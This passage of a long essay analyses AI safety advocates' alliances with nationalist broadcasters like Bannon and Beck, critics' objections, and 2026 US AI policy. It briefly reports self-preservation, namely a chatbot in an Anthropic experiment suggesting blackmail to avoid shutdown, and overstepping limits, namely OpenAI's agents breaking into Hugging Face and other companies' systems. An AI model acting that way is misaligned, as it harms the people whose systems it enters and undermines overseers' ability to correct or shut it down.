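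Other LessWrong users thought reliability was the wrong standard. When one of them asked whether they really had to ally with these people, another answered that allies don't need to be friends, and gave the example of America fighting beside the Soviet Union in the Second World War. He wrote that "you hold your nose and shake their hand" when someone sincerely offers to help save the world.

The comparison with the wartime alliance against Hitler supports both sides. The Soviet Union and its Western allies distrusted each other deeply and still defeated Germany, so a common enemy can be enough for a while. But Stalin had a pact with Hitler until June 1941, and he fought afterwards because Germany had invaded his country. A broadcaster has no comparable reason to stay committed to AI safety and can drop the subject whenever his audience tires of it. The alliance also ended with Soviet control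 of Eastern Europe, which is roughly the kind of outcome that people who worry about complicity have in mind.

One commenter was content for nationalists to support "stop building AGI" for whatever reason, without helping with technical research or agreeing about everything. He did think they would eventually have to accept some remedy for the "intelligence curse", a name for Harris's worry that rulers will neglect people whose work they no longer need. Another commenter thought the other issues mattered little compared with not building AGI. A critic replied that stopping AGI worldwide would require governments, including China's, to control advanced computer chips together, and that some nationalists want the United States to leave the United Nations. They might support a national ban, but it would work only if other countries adopted their own. The same critic doubted that national conservatives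 had much power, because they had lost to other Republican factions over military strikes on Iran and visas for skilled workers. He thought they could act as tie-breakers in single campaigns, such as the fight against a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Miller, who had just watched several members of the administration speak at NatCon, thought national conservatives had substantial influence.

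People in AI safety also worry about complicity with AI companies. Kokotajlo, who had been on Beck's programme that April, later told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in the movement risk being too cosy with the companies and too timid to propose anything that would hurt them. Someone who shares that worry may find Bannon's hostility to the companies reassuring.

### The quarrel over Miller's tone

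Part of the LessWrong dispute was about Miller himself. When someone called him a member of the community in good standing, Habryka disagreed. He said he liked some of Miller's work, but that Miller had broken too many norms of reasonable discussion, especially on X (formerly Twitter). Miller answered that X is for influence and persuasion, which AI safety needs, and that he communicates differently there than on podcasts, on LessWrong or in academic papers. Habryka accepted that standards differ from place to place but thought Miller was "overly aggressive" even for X.

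A gunman had just killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and Miller replied that the killer had been overly aggressive, but that posting opinions online was not. Habryka said he had written his comment before he heard the news. They then argued about the word "aggressive". Miller, who has taught animal behaviour for decades, wanted to reserve it for physical attacks and thought that applying it to speech gave censors an excuse. Habryka answered that both ordinary people and biologists also use it for threats and intimidation.

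Habryka also accused Miller of calling for violence, a far more serious charge than rudeness. He thought he remembered examples, but found no specific one when he scrolled through Miller's past posts. He felt that someone could argue that a few of the posts he saw were calls for violence, but none obviously crossed the line. He said that he might be wrong and apologised if he was. Miller said that he had never called for violence in any of his 80,000 posts, and another user who looked mostly found him speaking against it. This evidence does not support the accusation, but the complaint about insults does not depend on it.

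Another commenter accused Habryka of a double standard. The commenter had found only one swear word of Miller's own in all those posts, aimed at the Singularity, while Habryka swore at people fairly often. Habryka replied that swearing is much milder than a sustained attack on someone's character. The commenter also said that conservatives might be reading the thread to decide whether they wanted such allies, whereas almost everyone until then had assumed that the choice belonged to people in AI safety.

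### How the organisations choose their audiences

The larger groups have since behaved more like the commenters who wanted allies everywhere. Soares took the same book to The American Conservative and to The Lincoln Project. The Future of Life Institute has gone beyond interviews. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists the institute's Jason Van Beek among those who joined Bannon in asking Trump for mandatory safety tests before companies release their most advanced models. The institute also promoted a declaration of AI policy priorities whose signatories include labour unions and a conservative think tank. Working with such a range of groups partly answers Sotala's worry about taking sides, but it does not answer dr_s's objection about complicity, because Bannon gets the same benefit from a joint letter whoever else the institute works with.

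ControlAI chose its audiences for their size. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public knows very little about the danger and now gets much of its information from online creators. ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of Hank Green's science programme *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects of this kind, and its application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month.

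Science programmes largely avoid the problem of complicity, since Green does not lead a political movement that could claim ControlAI as a supporter. But their hosts may be less convinced of the danger. Green says he takes the warnings seriously but leans towards thinking it's silly to believe AI would kill us, whereas Beck endorsed Tegmark's warning and asked his audience to act on it.

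## Objections from the left and from the right

Bannon leads a political movement, and some of its opponents think anyone who shares a platform with him strengthens it. On LessWrong, dr_s raised a similar worry but decided that survival mattered more. Many critics on the left don't believe that superintelligence is coming, so they see no benefit that could outweigh that harm.

### Sharing a platform with Bannon

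In *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), published on the World Socialist Web Site, Joseph Kishore accused Sanders and the union leaders who took part in the assembly of "politically legitimizing the fascist right". Tegmark's institute organised the event in Washington on 15 September 2026, and Bannon spoke directly after Sanders. The site belongs to a Trotskyist movement that is hostile to both Sanders and the leaders of American unions.

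Kishore argues that Americans are increasingly angry at Trump and the whole political establishment, and that the joint platform was meant to confuse and weaken that opposition. He offers little evidence of this. Sanders called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing" in his speech, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), which doesn't fit an effort to protect Trump. But the event could have helped Bannon even if nobody intended it to. Tegmark was master of ceremonies, and Kishore says he introduced the two men in nearly identical language, praising Sanders for having "the courage to speak truth to power". People who had tuned in for Sanders therefore heard a respected physicist vouch for Bannon in much the same way.

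The charge of lending Bannon credibility is stronger against the assembly than against an interview on *War Room*. Soares spoke to viewers who already trusted Bannon, so he had little credibility to add. The assembly put Bannon in front of union members and Sanders supporters, many of whom would never choose to watch his show. A professor's visit may still help a host look respectable to outsiders, but Kishore was objecting to the shared stage.

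Kishore also attacked the institute's funding, which started with $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015. Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it about $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021. Kishore thought this funding made a mockery of speeches against oligarchs. Musk's donation is awkward for Bannon, who had named Musk as one of his four horsemen. Kishore added that in 2022 the institute offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by *Nya Dagbladet*, a Swedish outlet that he says promotes antisemitic conspiracy theories. The institute has said that it withdrew the offer before paying anything.

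Much of the left seems to have been less bothered. In the World Socialist Web Site's *Silence of the lambs* (2026), Kishore complained that publications around the Democratic Socialists of America had said nothing about Sanders appearing with Bannon. The socialist magazine *Jacobin* published three articles on AI that week, none of which mentioned the assembly. One used a photograph of Sanders speaking there but left out the original caption, which named Bannon. Kishore sees this as a cover-up, but he is a rival of the people he accuses. The editors may have been embarrassed, or they may have cared more about Sanders's bill, which the article endorsed.

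Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University, objects more broadly to working across party lines. She argues in *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy* (2026) that treating technology policy as ordinary bipartisan business under Trump is "appeasement at best, and fascist collaboration at worst". She wasn't writing about podcast guests; her main example is online age verification. She might be willing to debate it under a government that respected privacy, but she rejects it now because she expects this administration to use the data against its opponents.

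The same reasoning applies to mandatory tests before release, which Bannon and Tegmark's institute have requested together. The tests would give federal officials power over which AI models Americans can use. An administration could use that power to stop a dangerous model, or to demand one that flatters the president. Maréchal does not discuss this case, but the risk of misuse is a better reason for caution than an advocate's associations, because it would remain even if Bannon had never supported the tests.

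### Extinction and present harms

Other critics on the left object to Tegmark more than to Bannon. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), an episode of their podcast, the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who researches the social effects of AI, played clips from the panel on AI risk that Sanders had convened that spring. When Tegmark spoke of a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", Hanna called for endless screaming. Their guest, Maréchal, warned against assuming that the enemy of one's enemy is a friend, but she was talking about progressives who ally with effective altruists. She said she didn't know what Bannon thought about superintelligence.

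Hanna complained that talk of extinction takes "all the other oxygen out of the room". For example, she said SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, had crowded out work on discrimination, labour protections, copyright and data transparency. The governor vetoed it in 2024. A bill on discrimination by automated systems also failed that year, but the governor signed another that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. Bender pointed out that the Senate had devoted one of its nine AI forums to extinction and similar risks, but the other eight were on other subjects.

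The crowding-out argument is stronger when the coalition includes Bannon. Sanders and Bannon can both oppose superintelligence, but they are very unlikely to agree on racial discrimination or the surveillance of immigrants. Organisers who want to keep both men in the alliance will tend to drop those subjects, whatever their own views. This gives civil-rights groups a reason to dislike the alliance even if they accept the extinction argument, though neither Bender nor Hanna put it this way.

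Maréchal also thought the panel blamed the wrong thing. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons forget, she said, that nobody talks about bombs as if they made decisions. She thought the speakers drew attention away from the people who build and profit from a superintelligence by describing what it might do. She is closer here to Bannon, who usually asks who decides, than to Tegmark. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face two months later supports part of each view, because OpenAI was responsible for it but no person chose it. A rule about responsibility and a technical way to control such agents would both have been useful.

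Maréchal gave a less convincing answer to progressives who want to work with AI safety groups anyway. They say the same policies would reduce both discrimination and extinction risk. She replied that this can't be true because the extinction risk is made up. But two groups can support the same law even if one of them is wrong. Outside audits might help people whom an algorithm wrongly turns down for a job, even if superintelligence never arrives. Progressives would still have to check that the audits covered discrimination, since a safety group might be content with tests for hacking and biological weapons.

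These arguments depend heavily on the critics' disbelief in the danger. Bender thinks artificial superintelligence will never exist, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. That view concerns only imminent danger, so an expert could reject Tegmark's range of two to ten years and still think Soares is right about what would happen later.

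Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Salon in 2025 that warnings about superintelligence make it easier for AI companies to raise money and give them status. He was speaking mainly of warnings from the industry itself. Soares wants to ban what those companies are trying to build, but an investor may take from his warnings only that the technology will be enormously powerful. Acemoglu also said that artificial general intelligence might arrive sooner than he had once thought.

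Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that works on fairness and accountability, told the Inquirer that money going to the opposing camps had polarized the field. Policymakers, she said, either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. She thought this was weakening the response to AI's effects on civil rights. She was criticizing the wider conflict, not anyone's appearance on a nationalist show.

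### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, criticized only the safety movement's spending. In a November 2025 post, he said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their funding to a few donors. The donors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype; Buterin; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. Sacks was attacking the movement as a whole, though he posted within about three weeks of Bannon and Beck signing the October statement.

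The money is concentrated, and that is a fair point to raise when somebody describes AI safety as a grassroots movement. Sacks went further and said the money had changed public opinion, citing a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI did more good than harm. Those figures match an international Ipsos survey, in which the figure was 40 per cent in Canada and 36 per cent in the Netherlands. Even if American donors made Americans distrustful, something else must have produced the similar result in the Netherlands.

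Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, raised another doubt when he told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs rather than the fears the billionaires talk about. A successful propaganda campaign about extinction ought to have made people afraid of it, but they still rank it last. Some of the billion dollars also paid for work that is hard to call propaganda. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, had funded technical research at OpenAI and Anthropic. The foundation's spokesperson said that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and believed in AI's benefits.

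Sacks's other argument was about China. By January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he was equating calls for better safety infrastructure with deliberately giving up the race for AI dominance. Tegmark and Miller reply that nobody can win such a race. Tegmark said on Sanders's panel that Sacks had also called an uncontrolled race to superintelligence dystopian. If Tegmark is right about that, the two disagree more about whether anyone is close to building superintelligence than about what it would be like.

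The day before Bannon spoke at the assembly, Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Turns on Trump to Team Up With Bernie* quotes him blaming a "SICK conspiracy" of, among others, "Traitors, and Leakers". His targets included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had just called for the industry to slow down. A year earlier, Miller had told a mostly pro-Trump audience at NatCon to treat AI developers as traitors, whereas Trump used the word for people who warned about AI.

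### Whether the warnings help Anthropic

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs supported by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in the technology industry accuse "doomers" of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections.

The suspicion has some basis. Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the most important donors to AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic. Anthropic's founders promised to be more careful than their rivals, so a law requiring more care might cost them less to obey. Anthropic says good rules require more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. The groups making the accusation have interests too, since Anthropic's competitors fund them.

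The charge fits a moderate disclosure law much better than it fits the ban on developing superintelligence that Soares and Tegmark want, which would stop Anthropic's most ambitious work along with everyone else's. Bannon is not an ally of the company either. When Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September 2026, Altman agreed, which makes it harder to describe restraint as a scheme against OpenAI.

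Daniel Kokotajlo told the Inquirer that advocates were not raising the alarm in order to help AI companies. That answers the charge about motives, but a law can help a company without anyone intending it. Kokotajlo himself worries that many advocates are too close to the companies, and that the movement asks for too little regulation because it is reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. The super PACs, by contrast, think it asks for too much. If Kokotajlo is right, the advocates who are close to the companies are more useful to Anthropic than the ones who go on *War Room*.

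### Whether donors are using the populists

Wynton Hall voiced a similar suspicion on Bannon's own programme, *War Room*, in March 2026. Hall, who works for the right-wing news site Breitbart and had spoken in the same NatCon session as Miller, said that well-funded interests were using fear of job loss to push for a basic income. It is unclear whether he meant safety groups. His description fits some AI executives at least as well, since Altman has promoted basic income, although Maréchal says Altman is now backing away from it.

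It also fits Moskovitz, but not Miller, who attacked basic income at NatCon. Moskovitz was among the 363 signatories of a petition, read out by Bender and Hanna on their podcast in May, that promised money and effort towards a basic income. A *War Room* viewer who agreed with Hall could therefore have found Miller a useful ally while distrusting the people who finance other parts of AI safety.

The New Orleans meeting of January 2026 would be better evidence for a populist who wanted to argue that donors are using the movement. About 90 people attended, including church leaders, union representatives, progressive organisers and MAGA commentators, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The AI thought leaders who invited them had kept the guest list secret, so people learned who else was attending only when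 they walked in. Two months later Tegmark's institute issued the principles of its "pro-human" movement. The institute had the money and chose the subject, and its guests had the followers.

That is a fair description of how many coalitions start, but it doesn't mean the guests were fooled. Bannon was warning about AI long before these researchers are known to have come on his show. He also has his own enemies in this fight. emptywheel's *David Sacks and the Entire American Tech Stack Win!* (2025), a blog post about a newspaper profile of Sacks, relays Bannon's description of Sacks as a quintessential example of ethical conflicts. Bannon told the audience at the institute's own assembly, "We're not doomers," which would have disappointed any donor hoping to buy a spokesman for the extinction argument.

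Beck's circle also had worries before the petition. *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, published in The Blaze, is by a writer who helped Beck with a 2023 book warning about rapid automation. He was surprised to share nearly all of Sanders's fears, and concluded that the problems must be too obvious to ignore. He did not trust Sanders to solve them, because he suspected that the solution might mean heavy regulation or building left-wing standards into AI systems. He was wary of the same kind of thing that Hall described, but he blamed the left for it and still welcomed the agreement.

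### The attack on Altman's home

After the Molotov attack on Sam Altman's home, Chris Lehane made an accusation against "doomers" that is more serious than any of these objections. An account in the alleged attacker's name published a Substack post about Soares and Yudkowsky's book, but the post does not show that he watched *War Room* or Beck.

The worry behind the accusation is still reasonable, because someone who believes a company is about to kill his family may decide that attacking its chief executive is self-defence. Miller had rejected violence before the attack. Soares's argument also gives a practical reason against violence. If superintelligence will kill everyone no matter which company builds it, stopping one executive leaves the others free to build it, and only a ban that governments enforce on all of them would help.

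In Soares's account, Altman's replacement would be just as dangerous, but a short broadcast can easily leave that out. Beck and Bannon don't call for violence when they single out Altman, but both make him seem more important to the outcome than Soares does.

Advocates who never appear on nationalist shows also have reasons to use frightening language. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley about a video that had flopped. It described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. He found a detail in the research paper that let him change "blackmail" to "murder" in the video's title, and the video then got 10 million views.

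## Whether guests and hosts want the same policies

Bannon and Beck signed both the October 2025 statement against superintelligence and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a list of 33 principles released on 4 March 2026. Tegmark's institute published both documents, which go well beyond anything the Trump administration has accepted. Neither settles how a government would carry out the demands, and Bannon has since disagreed with his guests on that question.

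Beck signed the October statement before Tegmark came on his programme, and Bannon had signed by the time it was released, so Tegmark's interviews did not produce their signatures. Soares and Miller had been on *War Room* the month before and may have helped to persuade Bannon, though he was already hostile to the AI companies.

### The principles of March 2026

According to the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), a coalition wrote the declaration at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Besides Bannon and Beck, the endorsers included Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers and Tristan Harris. The list has since grown to 908 people and 313 organisations.

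One principle repeats the October ban on superintelligence, with the same two conditions for lifting it. Another forbids AI systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown, which covers Tegmark's red line on self-improvement. The declaration also calls for independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system "where controllability is not obvious". The reviewers could prohibit such a system, even inside a company's laboratory. Executives responsible for catastrophic harm would face criminal penalties, and AI companies would get no bailouts.

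The signers committed to less than this suggests. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, signed a few months after setting up a superintelligence team there. He says his kind of superintelligence would stay under human control, so he can accept a ban that ends once scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. Soares thinks nobody is close to knowing how to make it safe, so he would expect the same ban to last a very long time.

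The text also shows which of the movement's concerns were easiest to agree on. Perrotta reports that the coalitions opposing the accelerationists in Washington included, besides the populists, a pro-family coalition worried about suicides and deepfake pornography and a national-security coalition worried about Chinese influence. The pro-family coalition could be pleased with the declaration, which has a whole group of principles on children, families and addiction. Labour had less reason to be pleased, and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, supported only the "spirit" of the principles and attached its own statement about collective bargaining and displaced workers. The national-security coalition got a passing mention in the preamble, and no principle refers to China.

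The principles also do not call for a treaty, specify federal or state law, or name an agency to enforce them. These omissions probably helped attract signatures, and they mean that Bannon has not broken a promise by wanting something quite different on China.

### The letter to Trump

In May 2026, Humans First, the conservative group that Joe Allen now organises for, sent Trump a much narrower demand. The group's chair, Amy Kremer, is a veteran of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. More than 60 of Trump's allies signed. Around three dozen were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. Bannon and Jason Van Beek of Tegmark's institute also signed.

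The letter's signatories called for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier (most advanced) models before companies deploy them. They wanted Trump to require this by executive order, The Decoder reports. They pointed out that the government strictly controls nuclear materials and certifies aircraft, and argued that AI able to help design bioweapons, break into infrastructure or manipulate markets deserves the same care. "We know that we cannot trust these companies to police themselves," they added, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026).

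Government approval is a stronger demand than testing, because an official could refuse it. Tegmark had asked for something similar when he compared AI with medicines. But the passages that newspapers quoted are mostly about people misusing AI, and none of them mentions superintelligence. A company could satisfy such a rule by showing that its model won't help a terrorist, and then use the same model in private to build a more capable one.

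Trump responded within a week. On 21 May he was due to sign an order creating a voluntary scheme for companies to give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. He postponed it indefinitely while executives were still travelling to Washington for the ceremony. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he would not do anything to endanger America's lead over China. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributes the reversal to calls from David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licence in practice, and that a later administration could make it compulsory.

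So Trump had rejected, at least for the time being, a weaker measure than his allies wanted. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary system. Inside the government, the economic adviser Kevin Hassett had suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him, saying that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

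The administration was already considering an order when Humans First sent its letter. Several days earlier, on 11 May, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had written to Trump to commend his "reported intent" to screen frontier models before release. Officials had spent weeks negotiating the order's wording. Trump had scrapped the Biden administration's testing requirements in his first week back in office. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change of mind to officials' fear of Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking skill Allen and Bannon had discussed on air.

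The White House was by then restricting Mythos without any general rule. It opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable by some tests but did not get the same scrutiny. The restriction depended on what officials thought of one company's model and could end whenever they changed their minds, though a populist who wanted government approval of AI could have seen it as a small success.

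### Bannon and Sanders on the same stage

Tegmark's institute held its Pro-Human Assembly in a Washington ballroom on 15 September 2026. Nearly 300 people attended, by WKAR's count. The programme included clergy of several denominations, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Axios had reported that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, would also take part.

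Sanders told the audience that when you are racing towards a cliff, "you hit the brakes". Miller had used the same image at NatCon a year earlier, and draws the same conclusion from it. According to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping at their coming summit that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He was also preparing a bill with the Democratic congressman Greg Casar to ban superintelligence permanently, which is stricter than the October statement. Elizabeth Warren, the Democratic senator, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day.

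Bannon spoke next and agreed with Sanders about the companies, saying that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). On China, however, he called for the United States to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party immediately, before turning to regulation at home. He wanted to cut off all chips, including black-market chips, and all exchange of technology and knowledge. He also wanted companies to remove all Chinese nationals from their laboratories and send them back to China.

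The two men disagreed about how to act at home too. Sanders was writing a bill, while Bannon thought Congress would take too long and said the answer had to be executive action. A president can sign an order in a day, but his successor can cancel it just as quickly, as Trump did with Biden's. The declaration Bannon signed in March also includes the principle that decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society need democratic support and should not come by "unilateral corporate or government decree". Bannon could answer that an elected president has democratic support, though Trump was then using his authority to leave the companies alone.

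### Bannon's plan and a treaty

Bannon explained his position more fully to Steve Inskeep that week, in NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026). He believes AI has real benefits and wants it regulated, but he doesn't want to halt American development. He would begin with executive action while Congress works on longer-term legislation. "I want to shut it down," he said of Chinese AI, and he thought America could "because we give them everything". He thought cutting off China would give Washington time to build a proper regulator, perhaps something like the Atomic Energy Commission.

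Bannon's plan answers the argument that Republican leaders were using against regulation. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that weekend that a moratorium was impossible because China would overtake the United States. Tegmark and Miller call the race unwinnable, while Bannon proposes to stop China from competing, which is easier to tell an audience that already distrusts Beijing.

If the guests are right about superintelligence, an American company could build a system that nobody can control even if China were out of the race. Bannon's plan would help only if the regulator used the extra time to stop such a company, and he has not said what the regulator would forbid. The Atomic Energy Commission is an awkward model because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974, largely because those two jobs conflicted.

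The refusal to halt American development is the main conflict with a treaty. Under a treaty-based ban, each country would stop in exchange for the other stopping. If American development continues, Beijing has no reason to sign an agreement that restrains only China. The chip embargo is less of an obstacle. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still signed nuclear agreements with it. An embargo might even help, if China would accept limits on superintelligence to get chips for ordinary uses. But Bannon presented the embargo as a way to shut down Chinese AI and did not offer to lift it in return for anything.

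A chip embargo might also fail. China makes its own chips, though they are less advanced, and an embargo gives it more reason to improve them. Governments trying to enforce a ban would need to know where the powerful chips are, and American officials know more about chips that American companies designed and sold than about those from a closed Chinese supply chain.

Expelling Chinese researchers could work against the embargo. NPR cites a Carnegie Endowment study of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American companies or universities in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions years later. Bannon wants to keep American knowledge out of China, but researchers who returned there after years in American laboratories would take much of it with them. Some would surely move to another country instead, and the United States might lose their expertise as well.

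Bannon's wish for continued American development does not necessarily contradict his signature on the ban, because AI companies could go on building medical software and better chatbots while the law forbade superintelligence. NPR reports that he has also demanded a slowdown. But he has not said where ordinary development ends. Tegmark would draw the line at systems that improve themselves. The leading companies are already automating parts of their research, so that limit would interrupt work that Bannon seems willing to let them continue.

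Bannon suspected a trick when the heads of the leading labs called for a slower pace that month. He thought the largest labs wanted rules that would give them a "moat" against competitors and shift their financial risks onto the public. He has a point about the moat, since Google can afford a costly approval process more easily than a start-up can. But the government approval he demanded in May would give the largest labs the same advantage. His worry about financial risk does fit the declaration's principle against bailouts.

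### Who backs what

The table compares positions up to the autumn of 2026. A dash means that the person has no clear position on record here.

| Demand | Guests | Bannon | Sanders | Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to superintelligence | Yes. Tegmark's ban has conditions for lifting it | Signed the conditional ban twice, but wants no halt to American AI | Yes, permanently, with a pause on advanced AI | No |
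| Treaty with China | Yes | Wants to cut China off | Yes | Talked to Xi about "guardrails" in May, but rejects a slowdown |
| Testing before release | Tegmark wants mandatory standards | Mandatory, with government approval | — | Voluntary controls and outside audits |
| State regulation | Tegmark's institute campaigns for it | Opposed the 2025 moratorium on state laws | — | Wants one federal standard |
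| Breaking up large firms | Tegmark's institute opposes AI monopolies | Signed the principle against monopolies | Yes, including OpenAI | — |
| Cutting China off | Tegmark and Miller want China's agreement | Yes, with Chinese nationals expelled | Wants a treaty | — |

Beck signed both documents, but he has said much less than Bannon about how to put them into practice.

Guests and hosts agree most easily that states should be free to pass their own AI laws, which they can defend together even if they want different federal laws. In November 2025, Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 sets of state rules, as quoted in Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025). Tegmark's institute has an advertising campaign of up to $8 million for both state and federal rules. It has also worked with Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis,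 on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. However, a state can't sign a treaty with China, and a company could avoid a state's ban on superintelligence by moving its work elsewhere.

Breaking up companies is a left-wing demand that adds little to the extinction argument. Sanders told NBC News that OpenAI should be broken up so that its technology would benefit ordinary people. Bannon might well sympathise. Soares has less reason to, since he thinks superintelligence would be fatal whoever built it. Five small companies in a race could also be harder to monitor than one large one.

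More groups join the coalition when its demands are modest. A week before the assembly, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. They could make this request without agreeing on what the rules should be.

### Whether the allies followed Trump

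On LessWrong, dr_s predicted that much of the nationalist support would disappear if Trump decided AI was good. Trump never seriously sided with AI's critics. In October 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, dismissed "existential risk" from AI, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. In September 2026 Trump himself told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). The next day, he called AI doom a hoax in a post and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

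Bannon appeared at the assembly a day later and told Inskeep, "This is one we're going to have to disagree on." That is fairly good evidence against the prediction in his case. He had asked for mandatory approval in May and seen Trump turn down something weaker, and he was still asking for regulation four months later.

But Bannon was always the ally least likely to give way, because he has his own programme and had been fighting Trump's friends in the technology industry for years. He has also been cautious about criticising Trump himself. The May letter praised the president's "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership" and criticised the companies instead. It would be more informative to know what the pastors who signed that letter did after the hoax post, or whether Republican members of Congress would vote against Trump on AI.

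People with formal power mostly stayed closer to him. Axios had found in May that even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval, and Johnson was still opposing a moratorium in September. None of them had been on the guests' side to begin with, but their positions show that Bannon's independence had little influence inside the government. dr_s may have been too pessimistic about Bannon's loyalty to the cause but about right on how little that loyalty would achieve.

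By late September, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *View*, contrasted this position even with Xi's. Days later, Trump invited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI to sign a one-page accord. They promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, an outside auditor and reviews by each company's board. The promises are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding" and said the companies understood that "they have to self-police", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. In May, his allies had told him that the companies could not be trusted to police themselves.

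Other conservatives were content. In *The Golden Age of Super Intelligence*, a column for Gingrich 360, former Speaker Newt Gingrich praised Trump for putting the responsibility on the companies and warned that a new bureaucracy might drive them abroad. He also quoted the accord's statement that it may "over time" make sense to turn the steps into law. Tegmark's institute could build on that statement, although it doesn't commit anyone to anything.

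Other events are likelier causes of the accord than the appearances, the letter and the assembly that preceded it. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer, an Anthropic researcher had resigned in public, and the heads of the leading labs had asked for a slower pace. The populists' pressure may have helped convince Trump that he needed something to show voters. If so, they helped bring about an accord that lacked the compulsory tests and official approval they had asked for.

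Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, with instructions to consult religious organisations and public interest groups. By November, the White House had also asked staff at the federal centre that tests AI models to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. If Bannon gets the mandatory tests he wants, a body like this would run them, and a president who calls the danger a hoax would have influence over the results.

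Republicans lost both houses of Congress in the November elections, and Trump replaced Wiles with Stephen Miller, who designed many of his immigration policies. Bannon told a Reuters conference that he expected a return to "hardcore" MAGA policies. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Reveals Messy Stephen Miller Prediction* quotes him blaming the defeat on the Iran war and on unfinished work on deportations and skilled-worker visas. The quoted remarks don't mention AI, though a short news report may have left it out. For AI safety advocates, the result weakens the original reason for seeking support on the right, since Democrats will decide which AI bills reach a vote. But Trump can still veto those bills, and overriding him would take many Republican votes in both houses.

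## Whether the appearances change minds or divide opinion by party

Republican lawmakers would be easier to persuade to vote for an AI law if Republican voters wanted one. No known study measures whether the guests' interviews made those voters more likely to want one. Nobody seems to have surveyed Bannon's or Beck's audience before and after an interview, or compared people who were shown an interview with people who weren't.

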